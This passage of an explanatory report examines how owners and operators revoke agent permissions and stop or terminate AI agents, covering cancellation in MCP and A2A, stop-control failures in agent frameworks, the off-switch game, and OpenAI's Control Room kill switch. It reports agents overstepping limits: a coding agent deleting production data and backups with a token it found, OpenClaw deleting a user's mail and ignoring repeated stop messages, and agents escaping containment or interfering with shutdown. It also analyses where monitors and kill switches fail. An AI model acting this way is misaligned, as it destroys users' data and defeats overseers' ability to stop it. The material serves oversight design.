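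### What the tests and proofs establish

Zhu and Wang tested an implementation of the protocol in 17 cases, and all 17 ended as they had specified in advance. In the most informative cases, a worker process scheduled an effect, acknowledged a cancellation, and then attempted the effect anyway. Zhu and Wang compared what happened to this late effect under different measures.

| Measure | Runs | Late effect |
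|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Cancellation and retirement of the authority | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancellation, retirement and a fence | 2 | Refused in both |

The fence also blocked the work in two other cases, one after a restart and one with a process that had loaded its records before the retirement. The work was scheduled before the measures differed, so the comparison shows that the fence caused the refusal.

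A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results. Zhu and Wang then altered the recorded traces in 44 ways, for example so that a message was sent after the retirement. They recalculated the digital fingerprints each time so that a mismatched fingerprint wouldn't reveal the change. The checker rejected all 44 altered traces.

These numbers show that the program follows its own rules in the situations its designers thought of. They are not a success rate for real services, because everything ran locally and the "services" were only labels. Outside the tests, the case for the protocol rests on mathematical proofs. The proof that it never returns a false "quiescent" verdict needs nine assumptions, which fall into four groups:

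- *Complete lists.* The list of services and message channels includes everything the old authority can reach, and each carrier records which authority it depends on.
- *Unavoidable checks.* Every new or extended permission goes through the ledger, and no service accepts a request under the old authority after its fence.
- *Exact handoffs.* Each message has one identifier and one outcome, and work moves to another authority in a single step.
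- *Reliable records.* Nobody can forge signatures, a retired version never becomes valid again, and the records survive crashes.

The proof that the protocol eventually reaches a "quiescent" verdict also assumes that every service eventually responds and that there is a finite amount of work to finish. If a service stays offline for ever, the verdict stays negative or indeterminate, which is safe but may be inconvenient.

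Complete lists are probably the hardest to achieve. Nobody keeps a list of every service a home assistant has contacted, and the proof doesn't cover services missing from the list. Santos-Grueiro's first model of Kafka had this problem. It ended when all brokers had applied the deletion, so even a flawless proof about it would have missed the later write.

### Services that nobody can query or block

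Suppose the assistant has also sent a request to a small online shop. The shop offers no way to check for unfinished orders or block them, and it doesn't drop them after a set time. It may have finished with the request, or it may still place an order on Friday. The owner can't tell which from anything they can observe today.

A verifier that sees the same evidence in both situations must give the same answer in both. If it answers "quiescent", it is wrong when an order is still to come. If it never gives that answer, it can't confirm that the shop has finished, even when it has. Zhu and Wang prove that no verifier can avoid this dilemma, so the only safe verdict is "indeterminate". Better software on the owner's side wouldn't help, because the missing information exists only at the shop.

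If the shop gave a trustworthy guarantee that it drops unfinished requests after 24 hours, the owner could count the request as closed once that time had passed. Without the guarantee, the owner couldn't assume the request was closed just because a day had gone by.

What an owner can prevent also depends on the interface they use. Santos-Grueiro found that GitHub's own interface can refuse to merge a code change if somebody has altered it since the review. The GitHub tool for agents tested in the study lacked this option, and a controlled run confirmed that it could merge a different version from the one reviewed. An owner limited to that tool can be sure of preventing this only by refusing to merge at all.

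The relay could block the mail assistant's new requests to the shop but couldn't recall those it had already forwarded. The owner might therefore let the assistant read the shop's prices but place any orders themselves.

### Revoking a permission and removing an instruction

After an owner revokes a permission, the service refuses requests that need it. Whether an agent stops following a withdrawn instruction depends instead on the agent's memory and model. Suppose the owner told the assistant to delete newsletters after a week and later told it to keep them. If the assistant's memory returns the old instruction, the mail service will not stop the assistant from following it, because the mail token still allows deletion.

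Many memory systems mark an outdated fact as invalid but keep it, which preserves a history. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether agents still act on such facts. They loaded five memory systems with a withdrawn policy, such as a rule that one reviewer is enough to approve a software release, and its replacement. They then asked an ordinary question, and nine models had to choose between a safe action and the unsafe one that the old policy allowed. The test covered nine scenarios, with ten trials for each model and scenario.

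Two systems, Graphiti and mem0, returned the withdrawn policy even though it was marked invalid, and both always ranked it above the replacement. Graphiti did this in its default configuration, but mem0 did so only after the researchers turned off its filter for expired records. With these two systems, the models chose the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43%). The rate ranged from 15% for Grok-4-Fast to 60% for Gemini-2.5-Flash and did not follow the models' general capability. The models saw the text of both policies but not the invalid mark, so they could not tell which policy was current.

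Shen and colleagues compared six conditions, including no defence. Adding an instruction to ignore outdated facts lowered the rate only to 37%. Checking the chosen action lowered it to 18%, even though the researchers gave the check the text of the withdrawn policies. Filtering out marked records before the model read anything lowered it to zero, with or without the added instruction. A guard that also looks for contradictions between records lowered it to zero too. The guard can help when a system has failed to mark a record, but in those cases it sometimes also withholds current facts.

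In a further test with Graphiti, the models could call tools, including a shell and a channel for sending data out. The tools were decoys that recorded each call without carrying it out. Each of the four conditions had 360 runs.

| Defence | Runs with a dangerous tool call | Runs in which a secret leaked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 9 |
| Filter on the memory | 8 | 0 |
| Guard on the memory | 8 | 0 |
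| Refusal of dangerous shell commands | 62 | 7 |

The refusals had little effect because the withdrawn policy led the models to actions that the rule didn't class as dangerous. The rule blocked a command in only nine runs. Shen and colleagues conclude that the problem should be stopped where the agent reads its memory. Their result doesn't count against revoking permissions, though, because the models kept access to all the tools. If the mail service had withdrawn the right to delete, the assistant could not have deleted newsletters, whatever its memory returned. But it could not have deleted anything else either, so an owner who wants to change only one instruction has to rely on the memory.

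A filter on the memory can fail once an agent has written its own conclusion there. In the 62 undefended runs with a dangerous call, the first agent recorded its decision, and a second agent then received an ordinary question. The second agent repeated the dangerous action in 42 of these runs, and in 13 when the filter was applied as it read the memory. The filter removes the withdrawn policy but not the first agent's note, which is a new record that isn't marked as withdrawn. To withdraw an instruction fully, the owner therefore has to find the notes and scheduled jobs that came from it.

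A reviewing agent adds little protection if it shares the first agent's memory, because the same memory can cause both to fail. In a separate test, a reviewer was asked which action the policy required, without seeing the first agent's proposal. In 341 of the 354 runs where the first agent chose the unsafe action, the reviewer chose it too. When the filter was applied to both agents, neither chose it in any of 810 runs.

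### Effects that revocation cannot undo

Revoking access doesn't restore messages the assistant has already deleted. Zhu and Wang's "quiescent" verdict doesn't mean that earlier effects have been reversed or that information somebody has already seen has been erased. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that an agent's context can always be rolled back by cutting off the later text, while changes to the outside world can only partly be reversed. Restoring an assistant to yesterday's state would remove its record of the deletions but wouldn't return the messages to the mailbox.

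*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for restoring something exactly: a full record of the earlier state must exist, the person or program responsible must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen the changed state or acted on it. A deleted message that is still in the bin can meet all three, but a private message that the assistant has forwarded to a stranger cannot, because restoring a backup does not remove the stranger's knowledge of it.

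They also sorted 536 tools for agents into five classes by how far their effects can be undone. Of the 203 tools outside the read-only class, they put 115 (57%) in the class whose effects are hardest to undo. These labels are drafts. One of the two researchers reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the draft labels, and most of the others were stricter.

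Some effects can be compensated for, meaning that a second action makes up for the first. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of a cancellation message sent after a mistaken notification. It also warns against an "undo" button that suggests everything is reversible, and proposes marking the effects that no automatic action can make up for. Software that compensates automatically may hide such effects. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026), for example, describes a system that looks up a compensating action for each tool call and assumes that a tool without one has no side effects. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier is safer because it puts any call it doesn't recognise in the class that is hardest to undo.

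Compensation also needs permission, so once the owner has revoked the assistant's token, the assistant cannot move messages back from the bin or cancel the hotel. The owner has to do these things from their phone or authorise another program to do them.

### Backups and reversible actions

A backup helps only if the agent cannot destroy it along with the original. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reports the account of Jer Crane, founder of the software company PocketOS. A coding agent found an access token in a file unrelated to its task and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could delete data. The volume contained the production database and its backups, and Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

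Nobody could have revoked the token in that time. The backups were supposed to be a second safeguard, but one request deleted both the data and its backups. Crane later confirmed that the data had been recovered. A backup in another account, with a credential that the agent could neither find nor use, would have protected the data more reliably. For the same reason, the mail assistant's only backup should not be on the home computer.

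Restoring a backup can cause new damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, restoring a whole file from a saved copy also erased changes somebody else made after the agent's edit. Merging the versions kept those changes when they were in a different paragraph from the agent's edit, but somebody had to resolve overlapping edits. Similarly, if the owner replaces the whole mailbox with last night's copy, this morning's mail disappears. Copying back only the missing messages avoids this.

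It is often easier to make an action reversible before the agent takes it. When the assistant tries to delete a message, the relay could instead move it to an archive folder that the assistant doesn't have permission to empty. The owner can then restore all the messages, however late they notice the problem.

Sending mail has no equivalent, but the relay could hold each outgoing message for ten minutes. A held message carries residual authority, so the relay must drop it if the owner revokes the assistant's access during that time. This gives the owner ten minutes to stop a harmful message, but it also delays every ordinary reply by ten minutes.

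## Terminating an agent

Revoking the mail token protects the mailbox, but the assistant keeps running. It can still read files on the home computer, use a calendar at another company and ask the model what to do next. To stop it completely, the owner has to terminate it. They can ask it to stop, kill its process, or have the model provider stop responding to its requests.

| Act | What it depends on | What may keep running |
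|---|---|---|
| Asking the agent to stop | The agent or its harness receives the request and acts on it | Everything, until the agent acts; after that, any tool that doesn't pass the request on |
| Killing the process | The operating system, and a way for the owner to reach it | Other programs the agent started, scheduled jobs, and work that other companies have accepted |
| Refusing model output | Every model the agent can use is behind a check that refuses it | The harness, its tools, and any script the model has already written |

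A copy of the mail token still works after any of these, so an owner who suspects misuse also has to revoke the token.

### Cancellation in the MCP and A2A protocols

Many agents use two open standards to pass on a request to stop. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects a harness to tools and data sources, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent hand tasks to another. In both, cancellation is a cooperative stop.

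Under MCP, a harness can try to cancel a request by sending the tool's server a notice with the request's number. The server should then stop the work and free the resources it was using. It may ignore the notice if it doesn't recognise the request, has already finished, or cannot cancel that kind of work. Model Context Protocol (2026), the July release of the specification, also recommends a maximum time for every request, which applies even if the server keeps reporting progress, in case one side misbehaves.

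Longer jobs use *Tasks*, a Model Context Protocol extension in which the server gives the harness a task number and the harness checks back later. The server must acknowledge a request to cancel, but it doesn't have to stop the work. The task may still show as "working" after the acknowledgement and may end as "completed". The harness may delete its record of the task as soon as it has sent the request, and then nobody on the owner's side sees how the task ended.

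Cancellation also depends on the tool's code. According to Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation*, which documents the toolkit for the Ruby programming language, the toolkit never forcibly ends a tool. Long-running tools have to check periodically for a cancellation signal and exit early if they find one. If a developer leaves out this check, the tool runs to the end.

A2A similarly does not guarantee that a task will be cancelled. Under A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the server attempts to cancel the task and can return an error if it is too late to do so. According to Google Cloud's *Method*, the reference page for Google's version of the command, developers should expect no more updates about the task if the agent supports cancellation. A lack of updates is weaker evidence that the work has ended than a confirmation would be.

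This design makes sense because, as Zhu and Wang point out, remote work may already be irreversible, and the meaning of a cancellation depends on how far the task has got. The other side can often discard a task that it hasn't accepted. An accepted task may already have an entry in a queue, a running task may have passed credentials to other programs, and a task that is about to finish may do so before the cancellation takes effect. A cooperative stop also gives a program time to tidy up. If the mail assistant is moving 50 messages between folders, it can finish the current message and record where it stopped.

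With these protocols, though, the owner relies on two successive steps that both require cooperation. The owner sends a stop request to the harness, and the harness then sends one to the travel company's server. If an email has misled the assistant, or the harness has crashed, the second request may never leave the home computer.

### Stop controls in six agent frameworks

Most developers build their harness on a framework, a library that supplies the loop around the model and usually some stop controls, such as a pause for the owner's approval, a cancel command and a time limit. *Stop Means Stop* tests these controls in six open-source frameworks: LangGraph and its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI.

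For the study, Khan built a minimal workflow for each control and recorded exactly when each action took effect. The tests used no language model, so every failure came from the framework.

| Control | What an owner would expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Nothing sensitive takes effect until the owner decides | In all five frameworks that ask before acting, another action in the same step went ahead during the pause |
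| Resuming after approval | No action happens twice | Both versions of LangGraph repeated an action from before the pause; the three other frameworks tested did not |
| Cancellation | Nothing takes effect after the harness reports the run as cancelled | In all five Python frameworks, a tool on a separate thread finished its action anyway; in the JavaScript one, even ordinary code did |
| Time limit | Nothing takes effect after the deadline | Late actions in both versions of LangGraph and in Microsoft's framework; CrewAI reported the timeout only after the action had happened |

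A *thread* is a separate line of execution within a program. Cancelling a run ends the code that is waiting for the tool, but the thread running the tool continues. For example, the assistant's screen could show "cancelled" a few seconds before the mail provider receives the request to delete a folder.

Pausing one action for approval can fail to stop others proposed in the same step. Suppose an owner requires approval only for deletions, and the model proposes deleting a folder and emailing everyone on a mailing list in one reply. The framework pauses the deletion but sends the email. If the owner then rejects the deletion because the whole plan is wrong, the email has already gone. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request ran during the pause. None of the 363 actions that came after the approval in the plan ran during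 the pause, nor did any of the 331 unrelated actions in later steps.

One could object that the owner never asked for approval of the email. *Stop Means Stop* accepts that some of this behaviour may be deliberate, and claims only that it differs from what the controls' names and documentation lead people to expect. For example, LangGraph's documentation describes pausing the whole workflow.

It is uncertain how often this matters in practice. Khan gave five families of models ten purpose-written tasks and counted how often a model put the sensitive action in the same reply as another action. Through the most reliable connection to each, the rate was 14% for GPT-4o, 8% for Llama 3.3, 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and zero for DeepSeek V4-flash. The other actions were harmless lookups, so these rates measure how often there is an opportunity for harm, not how often harm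 occurs. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs with real models and unmodified frameworks. On a more natural set of customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and the problem didn't appear. Khan also found 13 public user reports that support the findings on repeated actions and cancellation.

The frameworks' different results show that better behaviour is possible. LlamaIndex Workflows passed the time-limit test, and the OpenAI Agents SDK does not allow a time limit on a tool it cannot interrupt, so the developer learns of the problem in advance. A test with Temporal, a system for running long jobs reliably, shows that cancellation also depends heavily on the tool. A job that sent regular signals to Temporal detected its cancellation and changed nothing, but the same job without the signals finished its work after the cancellation, as Temporal's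 documentation warns.

Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework. It holds each action until the owner has decided, drops rejected and duplicate actions, and refuses anything from a cancelled run. In Khan's own tests, it blocked all the failures and added about a millisecond to each change. Like any gateway, it works only if every action goes through it.

### The off-switch game

The model did not resist in any of those failures. A stop request sent through the model also requires the model to comply, and "The Off-Switch Game" by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows when an agent would have a reason to comply.

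In the game, an agent is considering an action and is unsure how much a person would value the result. It can act at once, switch itself off, or defer, which means proposing the action and letting the person decide whether to switch the agent off. The agent wants whatever the person wants, and the person knows whether the action is good.

Suppose the agent estimates that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4:

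- Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person allows the good action and switches the agent off before the bad one.

Deferring is the best choice because the person has information that the agent lacks. The more certain the agent is, the less that information is worth. If the agent puts the chance of a good result at 0.99, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring 9.9. If it is certain of a good result, both are worth 10, and it has no reason to prefer deferring.

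People also make mistakes. Let e be the chance that the person decides wrongly, whether the action is good or bad. In the first example, deferring is then worth:

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.4 × (−20) × e = 6 − 14e

With an error rate of 10%, this is 4.6, still much better than the alternatives. The more confident the agent is, the more reliable the person needs to be.

| Agent's estimate that the action is good | Acting | Deferring to a perfectly informed person | Error rate above which deferring is no longer best | What the agent does above that rate |
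|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 43% | Switches itself off |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% | Acts without asking |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% | Acts without asking |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% | Acts without asking |

An uncertain agent is therefore fairly safe even with an unreliable owner, since the worst it does is switch itself off. The danger arises when a confident agent has an owner who sometimes presses the button by mistake, even if the agent's confidence is unjustified. For example, an email that convinces the mail assistant that its owner wants the whole inbox deleted would move its estimate close to 1, and an order to stop would then look like a mistake by the owner.

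The game also assumes that the agent wants what the person wants and chooses by calculating expected value. Training may produce a language model that behaves roughly this way, but it isn't guaranteed to. In a 2025 test by Palisade Research, reported in Windows Central's *Elon Musk "concerned" by ChatGPT ignoring 7 shutdown commands in a row*, some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism they could access.

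### Killing the process

An operating system can force a program to end, and the program cannot block this. It usually also provides a termination request to try first, which the program can handle in its own way or ignore. Forced termination ends all of the program's threads, so it stops the tools that kept running after cancellation in Khan's tests, but it cannot recall a request that a tool has already sent.

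A sensible order is to ask the assistant to stop, wait a few seconds, and then force it to stop if it is still running. The wait lets an ordinary assistant finish moving its current message, and gives one that is ignoring the request only a few more seconds to run.

The owner needs a way to give the termination command without going through the agent. If they are away from home and can reach the computer only by sending the assistant a chat message, "kill the process" is a request the assistant might not carry out. A remote login to the computer would be better, provided the assistant's account cannot change it. A smart plug that cuts the power is cruder but doesn't depend on any software on the computer, though a laptop would keep running on its battery.

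Ending one process may not end the agent. Long-running programs often have a supervisor, a small program that restarts them after a crash, and it may treat a forced kill as a crash. The agent may also have started other programs that can keep running after it stops, or scheduled a job to restart it days later. In Anthropic's hosted service, a new harness can resume a session from its log. This is useful after a fault, but it means the operator has to close the session as well as the harness.

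### OpenAI's Control Room

The third way to terminate an agent is to cut it off from the model without stopping its program. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built Control Room, a central system for doing this, and was already using it across its research infrastructure. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*, the announcement followed a series of incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke out of containment, and other companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, have also developed kill switches.

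ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) gives the steps:

1. A researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment or an evaluation. The job's code registers with Control Room and links the job to an approved *safety case*, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run.
2. Control Room records the job and returns an identifier.
3. The job sends this identifier with each request for model output. The request goes to an *inference engine*, which runs the model on specialised chips.
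4. Before it answers, the engine asks Control Room whether the job may continue.
5. If the answer is yes, the engine produces the output and returns it to the job.
6. When a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the identifier as stopped.
7. The job's code keeps running and can keep asking for output, but Control Room now denies permission and the engine refuses.

The stop doesn't depend on the job's code, which is the part that an agent is most likely to influence. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, one order also covers every model and engine that the job uses, so nobody has to find them one by one.

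According to OpenAI, a job can continue to make progress for at most 35 seconds after Control Room receives a stop order. The delay occurs because engines cache permissions, so an engine may act on a permission granted before the order. Mail services that cache token status have a delay for the same reason. OpenAI wants to eliminate this delay, which would require either checking with Control Room on every request or sending a signal that cancels cached permissions immediately.

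An agent that acts once a second could take 35 more actions in that time. It could do much more if the model's last reply was a program, because the job's code can run that program without the model. Control Room therefore stops an agent from making new decisions and leaves the effects of earlier ones to other controls. Leaving the code running also helps if the alert was false, because the job may be able to continue from where it was with little lost.

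The design also depends on every engine running the check. A copy of the model on an engine that never contacts Control Room would answer a stopped job as usual, so OpenAI has to search its machines regularly for such engines and shut them down or connect them. Because a job's own code requests its identifier, Control Room also has to recognise when a stopped job tries to register again as a new one, and the engines have to reject a job that presents another job's identifier.

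The 35 seconds is OpenAI's own figure. CIOL notes that the company has published no independent test results and no figures on how often it has used Control Room or how many of those stops were false alarms. The system also covers only research jobs, so it wouldn't stop a customer's mail assistant. The nearest equivalent for that assistant is for the model provider to disable the owner's key, which would work only if the harness had no key for another provider and no model of its own on the home computer.

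### Detection, decision and enforcement

A fast switch helps only after somebody has decided to use it. The time an agent can keep acting has three parts:

time to stop = detection + decision + enforcement

Detection lasts from the start of the harmful behaviour until an alert, decision from the alert until a stop order, and enforcement from the order until the agent can no longer act. Control Room's 35 seconds covers only enforcement.

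The other two parts depend on monitoring systems and the people who respond to them. In August 2026, after its agents' intrusion at Hugging Face, OpenAI announced new protocols meant to keep it from losing control of its models during training (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Suppose a company's protocol allowed 30 minutes to raise an alert and another 30 minutes to decide how to respond.

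If an agent used all the time these limits allow, and Control Room then took its full 35 seconds, the agent would run for 3,635 seconds after it first misbehaved. Enforcement would account for about 1% of that time. If the agent deleted one message a second, cutting enforcement time to zero would save 35 messages, while halving the time for a decision would save 900.

A training run in September 2026 shows how long the decision to stop a model can take. An internal OpenAI model contacted an outside chatbot that its restrictions should have prevented it from reaching. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours later. OpenAI said the missing automatic stop caused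 "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

Detection worked, but the rest of the process failed. An enforced 30-minute limit on the decision would have ended the run about two hours earlier. The reviewer's acknowledgement shows only that somebody had seen the alert, not that anyone had confirmed it was false. The confusion is understandable, because people who expect a machine to stop a dangerous run may assume that a run still in progress is safe. A display that shows "stop ordered, not yet confirmed" would make that mistake less likely.

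Control Room would probably have helped in September. It gives monitors and people one place to send a stop order that doesn't rely on the job obeying it. But the 35 seconds don't begin if a monitor only raises an alert and never sends the order.

Letting the monitor stop jobs by itself would shorten the decision, but false alarms would then stop harmless jobs. As an invented example, suppose monitors raise 50 alerts a day, of which one is real. Suppose also that a person needs up to 30 minutes to review each alert, and that restarting a stopped job wastes two hours of its work. Stopping every job that triggers an alert would waste 98 hours of work a day on the 49 false alarms. Waiting for a person to review each alert would avoid that waste, but the dangerous job could run for up to another 30 minutes.

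Refusing output makes possible a third arrangement, in which the monitor pauses a job as soon as it raises an alert and a person then decides whether to let it continue. The 49 false alarms waste at most 24.5 job-hours a day, and the dangerous job gets no extra time to run. Control Room can pause jobs as well as stop them. Whether pausing first is worthwhile depends on the real number of false alarms and on whether the job can wait half an hour without breaking. Reviewers might also start to approve paused jobs out of habit, especially if 49 out of 50 alerts are false.

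### Failing closed and failing open

If Control Room breaks down, an engine that gets no response from it can either refuse the request (failing closed) or produce the output anyway (failing open). ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI chose to fail closed, so model output stops if Control Room goes down.

Failing closed loses work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 jobs depend on the switch and that it is out of service for four hours a year. Failing closed then loses 4,000 job-hours a year. Failing open loses none, but a dangerous job can't be stopped during those four hours. If a dangerous job appears ten times a year, at times unrelated to the outages, the expected number of missed stops is 10 × 4 / 8,760 a year, or about one every 220 years. On those figures, failing closed is worth it only if a missed stop is at least as bad as losing about 876,000 job-hours.

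But the switch's failures and dangerous jobs may well be related. An agent or intruder could overload the switch, or the same fault could affect both the switch and the job, as in OpenAI's December 2024 outage, which locked out the engineers who had to repair it. If just one in ten dangerous jobs also disables the switch, failing open misses about one stop a year, and failing closed is worth it if a missed stop is as bad as losing 4,000 job-hours. The case for failing closed rests mostly on such common-mode failures. Failing closed also gives an agent less reason to break the switch, because the agent would lose access to the model.

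Failing closed makes the switch a single point of failure. A mistake in one central service can stop everything that depends on it, including jobs that nobody meant to connect. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* describes a similar fault in July 2025, though it did not involve a kill switch. Engineers installed a faulty change on a cluster that mainly managed low-priority work. The cluster also managed some of the models that customers were using, so requests to one model failed more often for about 20 minutes, and errors in ChatGPT's search rose for about 35 minutes. A switch for research jobs could affect customers in the same way if somebody connected a shared engine to it.

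The switch is also a target, because anyone who can send it stop orders or overload it can halt a company's research. If the switch fails often, researchers with deadlines may be tempted to run engines that don't check with it, which would undo the protection.

Several measures reduce these drawbacks. Running copies of the switch on separate machines protects against the failure of one machine, but not against a faulty update that reaches all the copies. Saving progress regularly limits the work that an outage destroys. Engines can also keep using a stored permission for a limited time, so the system fails open briefly and then closed. A 35-second cache covers only the shortest interruptions. A ten-minute cache would cover many more, but a stop order might then take ten minutes to work.

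The right choice also differs between actions. If the mail relay lost contact with its switch, it could refuse deletions and outgoing mail while still letting the assistant read and sort messages. Stopping can also be unsafe. An agent halfway through moving a company's records to a new system may do more harm by stopping than by finishing, so the relay or gateway would need a fixed rule for completing or reversing such steps without the model.

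Stopping everything as a precaution can also be expensive, even when nothing has broken. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI paused model output for all research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed them one at a time to decide which could resume. The company says that meeting its new security standards caused "great cost and delays". A switch that can stop a single job makes such broad pauses less necessary, if the people in charge know which job to stop.

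A switch that fails closed can have a bug that makes it return "yes" for a stopped job. The switch would appear to be working, so the engines would still run the job. The operator therefore needs a second way to stop the job that shares as little as possible with the first, such as cutting the network connection or the power to the machines that run the engines. That would also stop many harmless jobs, but it wouldn't depend on the switch.

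## Controls in the user's hands

OpenAI has staff who watch its research agents and a central switch to stop them. The owner of a mail assistant has only a phone, a computer and some account logins, but these can stop most of what the assistant does. A *user-side control* is a power that the user can exercise through a channel the agent does not carry, meaning that the command does not pass through the agent or its harness. Examples include:

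- removing the assistant from the mail company's list of connected apps
- signing out every device logged in to an account
- ending the assistant's process at the keyboard or through a remote login
- freezing a payment card in the bank's app

Freezing a card works even if the user doesn't know which shops have the card number, because the bank refuses the payments. Some banks still let subscriptions through, and a freeze may not stop a payment the bank has already approved.

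Typing "stop" into the assistant's chat window isn't a user-side control, only a cooperative stop.

### The deletion of Summer Yue's email

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, posted that the agent OpenClaw had been deleting her email and that she couldn't stop it from her phone. It ran on a Mac mini computer in her home. She had used it for weeks on what she called a "toy inbox" before giving it her real one.

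Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, reproduces Yue's posts and describes her screenshots. Yue had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. Instead, it ran commands to delete mail. A comment in one command described a plan to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop, and finally, in capitals, "STOP OPENCLAW", but the commands continued.

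Yue then ran to the computer. She told the agent afterwards that she couldn't get it to stop until she "killed all the processes on the host", according to a screenshot quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026).

She blamed *compaction* for the loss of her original instruction. When a conversation becomes too long for the model to read at once, the harness replaces older parts with a summary. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger this. If she is right, the safeguard failed because of the volume of mail, without an attacker or a deceptive email.

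According to Gizmodo's *Meta Exec Learns the Hard Way*, the agent later said that it remembered the instruction and had "violated" it. This is weak evidence against Yue's explanation, because she had just told the agent that it deleted her mail without approval, and a model can write an apology that fits an accusation regardless of what was in its context earlier. But compaction doesn't obviously explain why the agent also ignored the messages she sent during the deletions.

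The wording of Yue's messages may have been the problem. PC Gamer (2026) quotes a reply to Yue claiming that sending only the word "stop" makes OpenClaw abort its current task, and that users should repeat it if several tasks are waiting. Yue sent several variations but never the word alone. If the reply is right, OpenClaw had a stop command that a frightened user didn't find in three minutes.

The account rests on Yue's own posts and screenshots, and PC Gamer allows that the incident may not have happened. Gizmodo writes that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while IBTimes UK writes that it nearly did. The word "trash" in the commands suggests that at least some of the messages went to the bin, where she could have recovered them. Still, nothing in the story is technically surprising, because in the tests of agent frameworks described earlier, stops failed even without a model.

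### Chat message, revocation or killing the process

Yue had at least three possible ways to stop the deletions.

| Control | Dependence on the agent | Time needed | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat message from the phone | Complete: the harness has to receive it and act on it | Seconds to send, but no guaranteed effect | Everything, if the agent ignores it |
| Removing mail access from the phone | None, if the agent cannot restore the access | Perhaps a minute for somebody who knows the page, plus any delay at the mail service | The running agent, its access to other accounts and files, and scheduled jobs |
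| Killing the process at the computer | None, once she reaches the keyboard | As long as it takes to get there | A mail token that still works, scheduled jobs, and possibly a restart |

The chat app on the phone was another way to send text to the agent's software, although the phone seemed separate from the agent. OpenClaw describes its Gateway as the local control plane for sessions, tools and chat channels, so a WhatsApp message goes to the Gateway on the home computer. OpenClaw's control page and command-line program also connect to the Gateway, so switching to one of them would not have given Yue an independent route.

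Even a message that reaches the model may not have the intended effect. *When Users Change Their Mind*, a 2026 paper, introduces a test for web agents whose users add to, revise or withdraw a request partway through. It cites earlier research in which reasoning models performed much worse when users interrupted them or changed the problem mid-task.

Yue might have been able to revoke the access from her phone, depending on how she had set it up. The commands in her screenshots used a separate program named gog to reach Gmail. She could have removed gog's access in her Google account if she had connected it through Google's usual consent page, but it might not have appeared there if it had logged in some other way.

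Suppose the agent deleted one email a second. It would delete 180 emails during three minutes of unanswered chat messages. Revoking its access within a minute would limit the loss to about 60, plus any deleted before the service applied the change. If Yue had been at an office 40 minutes away with no remote login, the agent would have deleted 2,400 emails during the trip home to kill the process.

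It is probably best to revoke the mail access before killing the process. OpenClaw's quick-start command installs it as a background service, which the operating system may restart after a kill. If the mail access is already gone, a restarted agent can't continue the deletions. Zhu and Wang's hotel example shows that work other companies have accepted can still go ahead after both steps.

### The argument that users are independent

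The case for treating the user as a separate safeguard has three premises:

- *Separate authority.* The account belongs to the user, so the mail company will remove an app at the user's request without asking the agent or its developer.
- *Separate channel.* The user can reach the mail company from a phone that the agent doesn't control.
- *Separate interests.* The developer may earn money while the agent runs, or may be reluctant to admit a fault, but it is the user who loses the mail. The user may therefore stop an agent that its developer would leave running.

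These premises do not ensure that the user notices the problem. Under the process-safety rules described earlier, an independent layer has to detect the problem, decide what to do and act. Separate interests help the user decide, and separate authority and a separate channel help the user act.

### When the agent uses the user's own login

Some agents work in the user's own browser, where the user is already logged in to mail, shops and perhaps a bank. The agent then has the user's authority as well as its own.

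This weakens the user's control. The mail company's list of connected apps doesn't show the agent, because the agent never connected as an app. To cut off its access, the user has to sign out that browser or change the password. If the user uses a phone to remove a connected app, the agent can open the consent page in the browser and click "Allow" again. It might also unfreeze a payment card if it can open the bank's website. And if the mail company emails a warning about a newly connected app, the agent can delete the email before the user sees it.

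A separate browser profile, logged in only to the sites the agent needs, avoids much of this. Services can also require something the agent doesn't have, such as a fingerprint on the user's phone, before granting or restoring access.

Removing access should be easier than granting it. If somebody removes an app by mistake, the user can reconnect it the next day, but if removal is slow, the user can lose hundreds of messages. A mail company could let any logged-in device remove an app and require a fingerprint only to reconnect it.

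### Learning about the problem from somewhere else

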